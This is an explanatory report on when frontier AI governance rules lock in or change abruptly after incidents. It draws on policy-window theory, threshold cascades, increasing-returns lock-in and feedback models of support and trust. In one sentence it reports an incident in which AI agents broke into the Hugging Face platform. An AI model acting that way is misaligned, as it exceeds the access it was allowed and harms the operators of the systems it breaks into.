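# Lock-in and abrupt change in the governance of frontier AI after major incidents

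## What it means for AI rules to lock in or change abruptly

AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and enforcement powers that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments and companies have written most of the rules for the strongest AI systems since 2022, often without having seen a serious accident involving one. Some of these rules may become hard to change, while others may last for years and then change within months after a single widely publicized accident. Political scientists, economists and complexity researchers have all studied when rules persist and when they change. The record for AI covers about four years, so much of the evidence has to come from outside AI.

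*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the firms that build them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples for March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable", so New York's law counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

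A *governance regime* is the set of public and private rules, deciding bodies and enforcement powers that apply to frontier AI in one jurisdiction. The EU's regime, for example, includes the AI Act, the European Commission as the body that enforces it against model developers, and the fines the Commission can impose.

*Lock-in* occurs when a regime persists because it has become hard to change, even if people would now prefer another. For example, a state's inspectors and companies may keep using a reporting form long after they agree that it collects the wrong facts, because they have all organised their work around it. *Path dependence* is the wider idea that today's options depend on the order of earlier events and choices. If one state legislates first and its neighbours copy the text, a better draft that arrives two years later has to displace a rule that companies already follow. Path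 dependence can exist without lock-in, since earlier events may rule out some options but leave the others easy to adopt.

A *triggering incident* is a sudden, widely known event that shows harm or danger. Political scientists call it a focusing event, and AI writers often call it a warning shot. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The EU's technology chief said this kind of incident was likely to recur, according to press coverage summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

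An *abrupt regime change* is a large change in a regime within months, after a long period of little change. An example would be a country that relied on voluntary promises for ten years and then, four months after an accident, required a licence for every new frontier model. President Trump's revocation of the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025 (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*) was fast, but it does not meet the definition because the order was only fifteen months old. A quick reversal in a young field is little evidence of how settled rules change.

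Writers on the long-term future also use "lock-in" to mean the permanent entrenchment of one set of values, or of one group's power, by an advanced AI. Here it refers to rules, which can be locked in for thirty years and still be overturned.

### Why a regime persists

A rule may stand unchanged for years because it is locked in, because most of the people with a say still want it, or because nothing has yet put it under strain. These cases look identical from the outside, and it is easy to mistake the other two for lock-in.

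A rule is likely to be locked in if people say they prefer another one but explain that switching would be too difficult or expensive. Stronger evidence is that they abandon the old rule once switching suddenly becomes easier, for example because the legislature has to rewrite the statute anyway. Evidence that people still want a regime is that they support it even when leaving would be easy. Legislators renew the rule when it expires, companies follow it where nobody checks, and newcomers with nothing invested in it choose the same design. A regime is untested if it has not faced a major incident, a serious rival proposal, a hostile new government, or a contested penalty. More years without such an event would not show whether the regime is locked in or still wanted.

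The categories can also overlap. A company that has paid for a compliance department may start to defend the rule that made it necessary, because the same rule now burdens smaller competitors. Its support is sincere, but also a result of the earlier choice. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) lists market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routine as the ways a course becomes hard or impossible to reverse. The list is plausible, but the white paper asserts it in a paragraph and offers no cases.

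California's frontier AI law was the first of its kind to take effect in the United States. New York and Illinois had nothing invested in it, yet they also built their laws around transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. This suggests that other states want the design, but it could also be path dependence, since copying California saves companies work. Whatever influence the first law had, later legislators could still choose different rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California gives 15 days, and that Illinois adds outside audits.

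The EU's AI Act is the other example. Kolt and colleagues judged in 2025 that it would be difficult to amend. In July 2026 the EU amended it, postponing the duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring to the end of 2027 and later, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. So the timetable, at least, was not locked in, but most of those duties had not yet begun to apply, and companies had invested less in them than they would have after ten years.

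### Early ignorance, late cost

Time matters here because of what is now known as Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Aston, set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Governments could steer a young technology cheaply, but nobody can predict its harms until people have developed it and use it widely. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is embedded in the economy, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

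Kolt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and conclude, counterintuitively, that the case for strong intervention may get weaker as the evidence gets better. Their analogy is a border closure in a pandemic, which does the most good early, when officials know least about the disease. After the infection has spread past containment, a closure achieves far less, even though officials know far more by then.

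Collingridge worried about entrenched technology, and policymakers also worry about entrenched rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that a government that responds too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious risks. An early rule can stop a dangerous practice from becoming established, but the rule itself can also become hard to change.

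Making rules easy to revise helps avoid lock-in, but it also makes them easy to abolish. Kolt and colleagues compare how existing frameworks handle revision. The US standards agency NIST calls its AI risk framework a "living document" and reviews it regularly. The AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but officials can update certain parts through secondary legislation and a code of practice. A US president can modify or revoke an executive order alone, which is how the Biden order was abolished. Kolt and colleagues add that none of these frameworks specifies what information should lead to a revision, though they do not count this as a defect, since very detailed rules work badly in unexpected situations.

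### The California Report on early choices

The California Report makes the fullest argument, for frontier AI, that early choices bind later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill. Bommasani and colleagues published the final version in June 2025. One of their eight principles is that early design and governance choices "can create enduring path dependencies". Their main evidence is the history of the internet.

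Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. There were warnings, including a 1976 article that counted 339 computer-related crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, tried to count the computers on the network by releasing a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day, and the press covered it heavily.

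This was a triggering incident by any reasonable standard, and the main response was to prosecute Morris, who became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The weaknesses remained while the network grew from a government project into a commercial one, in which internet providers, private networks and a mass of users all had a stake. By then, Bommasani and colleagues write, the security flaws had "effectively become locked in".

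The internet example applies less to AI rules than it first seems, because what persisted was mainly a technical architecture that machines must share to communicate. A legislature that wants to replace a statute faces opposition and expense, but it doesn't need every computer in the world to change over on the same day. The paper also notes that AI developers have more control over deployment than the internet's builders had, and can test systems in isolation. Its estimate of the damage is hard to use because it gives a figure of "millions of dollars annually" and, in the next sentence, consumer losses between 0.9 and 4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be hundreds of billions.

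Their tobacco case is closer to law. Robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. The first regulation, in 1966, required a single mild sentence on each packet, after companies had lobbied against anything stronger, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts. The companies did not reach their big settlement with the state attorneys general until 1998. In this case a weak early rule did precede three decades of delay. But the companies were also hiding their own research throughout, and a single case is not enough to separate the effect of the rule from that of the concealment.

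Bommasani and colleagues say they looked for critical moments at which regulation could have changed the outcome. Cases picked that way can show that early choices are sometimes hard to reverse, but not how often, because this method would leave out the ones that were easily reversed. The practical advice is still fairly sound. Legislators should, for instance, provide ways to update the thresholds that decide who falls under a law, and to replace the measure itself if it stops working. New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is one to watch, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling.

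Singer and colleagues apply the argument to California's AI law, which was in its first year of operation when they wrote. They predict that the state's first decisions on which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape how it manages AI risks for years.

### Policy windows

Old regimes sometimes change quickly, even though changing a regime tends to get harder as it ages. The best-known account of how this happens comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 study of the US federal government by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run largely independently of each other, and *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) usefully summarizes them.

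One stream consists of the problems policymakers could attend to, of which they take only a fraction seriously. A focusing event can push a problem to the top of a crowded agenda, but the problem rarely stays there unless the event confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

Proposals develop much more slowly. Officials, researchers and interest groups pass a draft around and soften it until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to the public. Attention fades too quickly for anyone to start this work after the event, so advocates prepare solutions in advance and wait for a suitable problem.

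In the remaining stream, politics, the people in power need both a motive and an opportunity to act. These may come from a shift in the national mood, pressure from interest groups, or an election that replaces them.

A *policy window* is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

An AI accident acts directly on the problem stream and may change the politics, but someone still has to draft a bill. Two equally bad accidents can therefore have very different results, depending on what proposals advocates had ready and who held the votes. An abrupt change may also be abrupt only in its last step, after years of drafting that few people noticed.

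Kingdon's account can explain any outcome if its terms are defined loosely, which weakens it as evidence. An observer can decide whether the window was open after seeing whether the law passed. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, and they acknowledge a long-standing complaint that researchers use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. To test the idea, an observer has to record before the vote whether a finished proposal existed and whether its supporters had a majority.

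Collingridge's and Kingdon's accounts are in tension because an incident supplies the missing knowledge about harm, and creates pressure to act on it, when the technology may already be hard to control. Thresholds and feedback determine whether a short burst of pressure can overcome difficulty that has built up over years, and formal models can make both precise.

### From attention to survival

Attention is easy to mistake for change, so this report records which of five stages each episode reached: attention, proposals, adoption, enforcement and survival. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines successful adoption as the point when a government chooses one of several competing ideas and formally makes it public policy. Companies can also adopt rules for themselves, so adoption may be binding or voluntary. Enforcement means that somebody checks compliance and acts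 on violations. Survival means that the rule still holds after public attention fades, and ideally after a change of government. The stages can occur in a different order, since on Kingdon's account proposals often exist before anyone pays attention.

Suppose that an AI agent disables the booking systems of forty hospitals in an invented country for two days. The story leads the news for three weeks. Members of parliament hold hearings and introduce four bills, and the developer promises an outside audit. Then a bank fails, news coverage shifts to the bank, and no committee ever votes on the bills. A year later, any company can release the same kind of agent under the same law as before. A pollster in the second week would have reported a turning point, but the incident produced only attention, proposals and one voluntary commitment, and the country's regime barely changed.

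Even a binding AI law can be blocked and replaced. Colorado adopted a general AI law, but in April 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from starting to enforce it, and in May the state repealed and replaced it, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

The regimes that apply to frontier AI in December 2026 have reached different points on this scale. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had binding duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents, an early step of enforcement. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. US federal arrangements are voluntary, and Tam notes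 in *United States* that several bipartisan bills with mandatory requirements have yet to become law. The White House reached an accord with six technology companies in September 2026. Its first deadlines are an external auditor for each company by the end of December and a review by an independent board committee by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Many developers also have their own safety policies, which name danger thresholds and promise specific action if a model crosses them. California now requires large developers to publish such frameworks, so part of what began as a private promise is now a legal duty. Most of these rules are so new that it is fairer to call them untested than locked in.

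## How threshold and feedback models work

Two countries where people hold almost the same opinions about AI rules can suffer the same accident and end up with very different laws. Simple models from sociology and economics show how this can happen, and what effects an incident must have to produce a large and lasting change. Nobody designed the models below for AI rules, and most of the numbers in them are invented, so they cannot predict the effects of a given incident.

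A *threshold* is the level of support, harm or pressure at which a person or system changes behaviour. *Positive feedback* occurs when a change produces more of the same change. For example, each new supporter of a bill can make it safer for the next to speak up. *Negative feedback* occurs when a change produces forces that reverse it. For example, the cost of complying with a new rule can turn companies against it.

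### Thresholds in a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options where what each person gains or loses depends on how many others choose each one. His main example is joining a riot, which becomes safer as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to arrest any one person. He suggests the same reasoning applies to strikes, voting, migration and leaving a boring lecture.

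In his model, a person's threshold is the share of the group who must join before that person does. Someone who enjoys rioting and has little to fear from arrest may have a threshold of zero and start alone, while a respectable citizen may wait until 80 or 90% of the crowd has joined. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons, because the threshold marks only the point where the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs.

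Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. He then swaps the person with threshold 1 for someone with threshold 2, which raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51. The same person breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter.

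A newspaper would describe one crowd as radicals and the other as a troublemaker watched by solid citizens, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what their group does.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are x or lower, and r(t) the share that has joined by period t. Then:

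r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

If 60% of people have joined so far, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next period. The process stops when F(r) = r, where r is the share who have joined and F(r) is the share with a threshold of r or less, because nobody still outside has a threshold low enough to join.

Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, his equation gives a riot of about four people. With a standard deviation of 13, practically everyone joins. The average threshold is the same, but a few more people have thresholds low enough to join early. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in collective action to its distribution. A poll that reports only average support for AI regulation leaves out the distribution.

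The model also shows why an incident can affect places so differently. Suppose two parliaments have 100 members each, and only one member of each openly supports a strict AI law. In the first, the thresholds are those of the stalled riot, with nobody at 1 and two people at 2. In the second, the other 99 members all have a threshold of 50. If an accident then lowers every threshold by one, the first parliament ends up with 100 supporters and the second still has one. Counting open supporters before the accident would not have revealed the difference.

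Granovetter takes people's preferences as given. In the simple version of his model, people can join but never leave, so it cannot show whether support fades once an incident is out of the news.

### Hidden preferences

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses political revolutions to explain why cascades like these take people by surprise. People who have come to dislike their government tend to hide it for as long as the opposition seems weak. A government can therefore look unshakeable and then lose its support when an event, even an otherwise insignificant one, makes the opposition seem slightly larger. In hindsight the collapse may look inevitable.

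In Granovetter's terms, outsiders can count the people who have joined but cannot see the thresholds of the rest. Participants cannot see them either, and each may think hardly anyone else wants change. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran adds that people dislike hiding their preferences and are worse off for doing so, so they have a reason to stop as soon as it seems safe.

An executive at an AI company might privately accept a licensing requirement but keep quiet while competitors oppose it. A legislator might do the same if party leaders object. If many people are in this position, an incident could lead more of them to voice support than the public record suggests.

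The theory is hard to test because after any surprise it is easy to claim that people had been hiding their views. Anonymous surveys from before the incident would help, though some people mislead pollsters too. Even an honest answer doesn't reveal a person's threshold, since someone may want strict rules but never be willing to say so first. Researchers can observe tipping directly in laboratory experiments, but in groups much simpler than a parliament.

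### How an early lead locks in

Granovetter's crowd decides whether to join a single movement, whereas legislators often choose between rival designs for a law. The best-known model of that kind of choice is about technologies and comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He had worked through most of the steps in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

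Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between options A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because manufacturers improve a machine as they learn how customers use it.

Suppose people choose between options A and B. Each values their preferred option 4 points more than the other, and every earlier adopter adds 0.5 points to the option they chose. Someone who prefers B loses 4 points by choosing A but gains 0.5 points for each adopter in A's lead. Once A leads by more than 8 adopters, every newcomer chooses A, even those who prefer B, and the lead can only grow. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the required lead is the taste difference divided by the benefit per adopter. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives an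 example in *Path Dependence* with a taste difference of 2 and a benefit of 0.1, where the lead must exceed 20, as with 80 adopters against fewer than 60.

Until one option gets that far ahead, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. Standard results for such random walks give an average of 81 adopters before lock-in, if people who are exactly indifferent follow their own taste. Doubling the benefit per adopter to 1 point reduces the average to 25, so stronger positive feedback leaves less time to influence the outcome.

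The order in which people arrive can matter more than their preferences. Suppose 50 adopters prefer A and 50 prefer B. If they arrive alternately, neither option leads by more than one, and each ends up with 50 adopters. If nine people who prefer A happen to arrive first, the other 91 all choose A, including the 50 who prefer B.

Arthur points out that small subsidies stop working after lock-in. When A leads by nine, a subsidy of slightly more than half a point would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it. When A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 46 points. A large enough subsidy still works, but it may drive A out of the market, which makes it hard for a government to preserve both options. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that reversal becomes more expensive with the number of adopters rather than with time.

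In another version of the model, lock-in leaves the adopters worse off in total, although the earliest ones do well. All adopters have the same preferences, and at the start A is worth 10 points to them and B is worth 4. A's value rises by one point for every ten people who adopt it, and B's rises by three. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 points, but B would have been worth 31 if the same 90 people had chosen it.

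For AI rules, the adopters could be US states choosing between two drafts, with each adoption making the same draft easier for the next state to adopt. California, New York and Illinois may be an example, but a lead of three states would be decisive only if legislators care a lot about matching other states. Legislators can also postpone a bill or amend it later, and lobbyists promote particular drafts. Arthur's model allows for none of this, so it probably overstates how firmly early choices bind a legislature.

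### Is inferior lock-in common?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that lock-in to a bad choice is much rarer than Arthur's model suggests. They separate three claims that they think other writers had mixed up. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a country settles on one of two equally good video formats. In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew at the time. The strongest claim is third-degree path dependence, in which people passed up a better choice that was possible with the knowledge and institutions they had, or have not made a switch that would be profitable now. They say that only this third type is a market failure.

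They doubt that such avoidable mistakes last, because someone can usually make money by correcting them. In Arthur's example with the inferior outcome, a company that owned B could sell it at a loss until enough people had adopted it, then raise the price. If correcting a mistake would cost more than it gained, they don't count the result as inefficient.

The most famous dispute is about the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with it even though the Dvorak layout was better. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind Dvorak's reputation were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6%. Puffert, who defends the idea of path dependence, cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that the advantage is about 10%, but accepts that retraining typists would not be worth the cost.

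Puffert mainly replies that Liebowitz and Margolis attack a claim his side seldom made. People often become locked in because they cannot foresee how a technology will develop, and the outcome still depends on history even if nobody made an avoidable mistake. David likewise argues in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that critics have misjudged what path dependence implies for policy.

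The best counterexample in Puffert's account is the small coal wagon, which British railways kept until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But mines owned many of the old wagons, and regulations obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. After the Second World War, the government nationalised the mines and the railways, and the old wagons were soon replaced. An earlier study had defended the small wagons as efficient for small deliveries, and Puffert admits that Scott did not ask whether changing the regulations earlier would have been worth the cost. This case is closer to AI governance than the keyboard case is, because a rule that had once been reasonable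 helped to keep the inefficient system in place.

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their negative finding to private markets and write that in "nonmarket contexts less is known." Their argument only partly applies to legislation. Nobody owns a better statute, so nobody can profit by selling it cheaply at first. But a legislature can move every company in its territory to a new rule on the same day, which the railways could not do with their wagons. So if a bad AI law persists within one country, failure to coordinate probably does not fully explain it, and the companies that benefit from the law may be defending it. Arthur's model fits better between countries, where no single body can order a switch.

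### A model in which support can rise and fall

People cannot reverse their decisions in Arthur's model of technology adoption or Granovetter's model of riots. Support for strict AI rules can grow after an accident and then shrink, so modeling it requires an equation that allows both.

Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, gives a suitable one, although its subject is how conversations break down. Two people can keep repairing their misunderstandings or give up, and each finds repair more worthwhile if the other is also trying. The same equation can describe decision-makers who find it easier to back strict rules when others do:

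next support = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(aq − k)))

Here q is the share of people who now support strict rules, and k measures the deterrents to supporting them, which could include angry donors or fear of falling behind a rival country. The benefit of joining other supporters is aq, so a larger a means that other people's support matters more. The number b measures how sharply people respond to the balance between aq and k. When aq equals k, half of them support the rules in the next period.

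Next period's support forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against present support. Support stays the same wherever the curve crosses the diagonal, where the two are equal. A shallow curve crosses the diagonal once, so support always returns to the same level. A steep curve can cross it three times, which produces a low and a high stable state with an unstable dividing point between them. The curve's steepest slope is ab/4, which must exceed 1 for three crossings, so two stable states are possible only if ab is greater than 4.

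*Bistability* means that two stable states exist under the same conditions. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes a similar result from about the time of Granovetter's paper, when Thomas Schelling found that one population may have several possible resting points.

For example, if a = 1, b = 8 and k = 0.5, the stable states are about 2% and 98%, and the dividing line is at 50%. Support shrinks to the lower state if it starts at 45% and grows to the upper state if it starts at 55%.

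The cost k also has to lie in a certain range. Litchiowong derives its limits from the points where the curve just touches the diagonal with a slope of exactly 1:

q = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/(ab))), and k = aq − (1/b) ln(q/(1 − q))

With a = 1 and b = 8, the curve touches the diagonal at support levels of about 15% and 85%, which correspond to costs of 0.37 and 0.63. At costs below 0.37, the low state disappears and support rises to the high one. At costs above 0.63, the high state disappears and support collapses to the low one. Between these costs, the level support settles at depends on its earlier level.

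The gap between the two switching points is called *hysteresis*. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21 has the same kind of gap. In this model, support for strict rules becomes high only if the cost falls below 0.37, but it then stays high until the cost exceeds 0.63. Advocates therefore need unusual conditions to reach high support, but those conditions can be temporary.

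### A short and a long incident

Suppose an incident makes opposition to strict rules embarrassing and reduces the disadvantage of supporting them from 0.5 to 0.2. After two periods, media attention fades and the disadvantage returns to 0.5. In a second scenario, it stays at 0.2 for three periods.

| Period | Support if pressure lasts two periods | Support if it lasts three |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before | 2% | 2% |
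| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 47% | 91% |
| 4 | 45% | 96% |
| 5 | 39% | 98% |
| 6 | 30% | 98% |
| 7 | 16% | 98% |
| 8 | 6% | 98% |

In the shorter case, support reaches 49%, just under the dividing line, and then falls back. The decline is slow at first, so someone looking at periods 3 and 4 might conclude that opinion had settled at a new level. With one more period of pressure, support rises well past 50% and stays high after the cost returns to normal.

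The outcome is sensitive to small differences, as in Granovetter's riot. If the incident cuts the cost to 0.19 instead of 0.20, two periods are enough, and if it removes the cost altogether, one is enough. A cut to 0.4 has no permanent effect, however long it lasts, because the low state still exists at that cost. Support rises to about 6% and drops again when the pressure ends. A mild scandal that runs for a year can therefore achieve less than a severe one that runs for a month.

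Positive feedback also has to be strong enough for the change to last. With b = 3, ab is less than 4, so there is only one stable state, at 50% when the cost is 0.5. The same three-period incident lifts support to 87%, close to the 91% in the table, but support then drifts back to 50%. An observer can't judge from the peak whether the change will last, and has to check again after the pressure has gone.

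Litchiowong extends the model to two parties who respond to each other, possibly with different strengths. Instability then requires the product of their two values of ab to exceed 16, though even that doesn't guarantee it. Two parties with values of 3 can't produce tipping, but a party with a value of 3 and one with a value of 6 can, because the product is 18. If the parties were legislators and AI companies, for example, companies that responded only modestly to legislators could still be part of an abrupt change if the legislators responded strongly to them.

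A jump in support from 2 to 98% of decision-makers would make a law likely but not certain to pass, and hysteresis offers one reason why the law might survive the return of normal politics. The equation does not represent enforcement. The model also holds a, b and the normal cost fixed, while a real law may raise the cost of supporting it once companies start paying for compliance. That negative feedback could push k past 0.63 and undo the change. Companies that have already paid to comply might instead start to defend the law, which would lower k. Other models deal specifically with AI developers and regulators and include more detail about what each side gains.

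### Slow change, shocks and speed

A system can also tip without any incident. Suppose the cost of supporting strict rules, k, falls gradually, perhaps because testing AI models gets cheaper. As k falls from 0.5 to 0.4, stable support rises only from 2% to 6%, and at 0.37 it is still about 12%. A further fall to 0.36 removes the stable state with low support. Support then takes another twelve periods to reach 24%, but only five more to reach 94%. A journalist might attribute the final surge to a minor scandal from that month, when the cause was years of falling costs.

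An incident can tip the system by pushing support across the dividing line, even if conditions have not changed beforehand. Conditions can also return to normal afterwards, as in the three-period case. This is the clearest formal model of a triggering incident, although in practice a change in conditions and a shock can combine. If costs have already fallen to 0.4, the dividing line is much lower than 50%, so a smaller incident is enough to tip the system.

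Ordinary random events seldom move a large system from one stable state to another. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (Ma, Sudakow and colleagues, 2025) analyses models of magnetism in which each particle points up or down and tends to align with the others. Random disturbances occasionally flip the whole magnet, but the typical waiting time grows exponentially with the number of particles because unrelated disturbances mostly cancel out. By analogy, many small, unconnected complaints about AI may not change a large legislature's position, while one famous accident pushes most of its members in the same direction at once. A board of five regulators could flip more easily by chance, for instance if two of them retire.

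A system can also tip because of the speed of a change, failing under a rapid change that it could have coped with if it had happened slowly. Suppose that each year a regulator closes half the gap between the AI models it can test and the best ones available, and that companies then improve their models by 4 points. Starting from zero, the gap grows to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 points and never exceeds 8, however long this continues. If companies instead improve their models by 6 points a year, the gap reaches 10.5 points in the third year. If companies stop submitting models once the gap passes 10, because the tests are no longer informative, the regulator loses access, learns more slowly and falls further behind. The models have improved by 18 points in total by then, and the regulator would have kept the gap below 8 if the same improvement had come at 4 points a year.

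In the support equation alone, the speed at which k changes cannot cause tipping. Whenever k is between 0.37 and 0.63, the low state is below 15%, the high state is above 85%, and the dividing line is between those two levels. Moving k within that range, at any speed, therefore never carries support across the line. Tipping by speed requires something that adjusts with a delay, such as the regulator's knowledge. This kind of tipping deserves attention in AI governance because it can make a regime fail without an accident and without anyone turning against it.

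### Early-warning signals

As a system slowly approaches a threshold, it should take longer to recover from small disturbances. In the support model, suppose a minor news story raises support one percentage point above its low stable level. About 0.17 of that point remains in the next period when the cost is 0.5, about 0.48 when it is 0.4, and about 0.82 when it is 0.37. Support also fluctuates more as the cost falls, because old disturbances linger while new ones arrive. The same random noise produces roughly three times as much variance at a cost of 0.37 as at 0.5.

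Researchers look for these signs, slower recovery and rising variance, in systems from ecosystems to people's moods. Litchiowong tested for them in 652 conversations between Wikipedia editors. The conversations that broke down showed signs such as increased variance in the speakers' choice of words, but the effects were small, between 0.20 and 0.36 standard deviations. A second set of 1,169 conversations, with shorter threads and noisier labels, gave mixed results. Part of the analysis used each speaker's later messages, so it shows a pattern in hindsight, not that anyone could have predicted the breakdowns. Litchiowong acknowledges that other models might explain the results equally well.

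Policy data are much sparser than this. Suppose a polling firm asks the same question about AI rules twice a year, and a researcher compares the variance in ten early polls with the variance in ten later ones. A conventional test at the 5% level requires the variance to rise by a factor of about 3.2, so even the threefold rise in the example would fall just short. Collecting the twenty polls would take ten years, more than twice as long as governments have been writing rules for frontier AI. Legislative votes are even rarer, and each concerns a different bill.

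Even with more data, an approaching threshold could be hard to detect. Polls record what people are willing to say, which on Kuran's account may hardly change until the cascade begins. Variance can also rise for reasons unrelated to a threshold, such as a run of unusually newsworthy incidents. And if a sudden shock pushes the system over its threshold, there may be no gradual approach to detect, since the system can be far from the threshold the day before the accident.

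It may be more practical to compare how long support for strict rules takes to fall back after successive small incidents. If it used to take a month at most and now takes six, the regime may be closer to tipping than it appears from the level of support. This comparison only works if the incidents are of similar size, and AI incidents in 2026 were mostly larger than earlier ones.

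## Formal models of trust, regulation and AI developers

Recovery time is also the central quantity in a model specifically for AI governance. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) examine when public trust recovers after a fall and when it keeps falling. They model people's confidence in AI systems that governments use for decisions, such as who receives welfare, and the controversy people perceive around those systems. The model contains no laws or regulators, so it covers only attention, the earliest stage of change.

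### Trust and controversy

People's trust in the next period depends on the trust of those they listen to, their own initial trust, and the current controversy:

T(t + 1) = AWT(t) + (I − A)T₁ + BS(t)

T lists each person's trust, and T₁ lists their initial trust. W records who listens to whom, and A records how strongly others influence each person, so initial trust has weight I − A. S is the controversy each person perceives. B is negative and sets how much controversy lowers trust.

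Controversy builds up in a memory, H:

H(t + 1) = γH(t) + αT(t) + βS(t), and S(t + 1) = μ + H(t + 1)

Here μ is the background level of controversy, γ is the share of the memory that carries over to the next period, β measures how much controversy leads to more controversy, and α measures how much trust adds.

In Lai and colleagues' model, trust adds to controversy. They reason that people may react more strongly when a system they relied on fails, but they call this a modelling choice, not an empirical claim. The choice has a large effect on how the model works because it makes the link between trust and controversy a negative feedback, in which controversy lowers trust and lower trust then dampens controversy. The runaway growth in their simulations comes from controversy generating more controversy. If distrust increased controversy instead, which seems at least as plausible, the link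 would be a positive feedback and the system would become unstable sooner.

Both rules are linear, so each period multiplies any disturbance by the same matrix. The matrix's *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks per period. The system is stable if this factor is below 1. After ten periods, about 20% of a disturbance remains if the factor is 0.85 and about 90% if it is 0.99, while at 1.02 the disturbance has grown by 22%. In the simulations the spectral radius is close to γ + β, so the system becomes unstable when γ + β reaches about 1.

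Initial trust does not appear in the matrix, so a trusted system can be fragile. Suppose people in one country trust its AI systems and people in another are sceptical, but the matrix has a spectral radius of 0.99 in the trusting country and 0.6 in the sceptical one. The effects of a scandal take about 69 periods to halve in the trusting country and fewer than two in the sceptical one. A poll of trust levels would wrongly make the trusting country look more robust.

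Lai and colleagues also compared three ways of connecting ten people: in a random network, in two echo chambers, and around one central influencer. The two groups' levels of trust stayed further apart in the echo chambers, but the system became unstable at nearly the same point in all three networks. The instability point is similar only when memory dominates the other effects.

A triggering incident cannot switch the regime in this baseline model because it changes the current levels of trust and controversy but not the matrix. The effects of a scandal, whatever its size, eventually fade if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1 and grow until trust leaves its meaningful range if the radius is above 1. Switching the regime requires a structural change, such as longer memories or news coverage that generates more coverage. An incident might cause such a change, for instance if newspapers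 responded by hiring permanent AI reporters, but the model does not include this. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that real trust probably does show tipping and hysteresis.

### A legal rule with two stable positions

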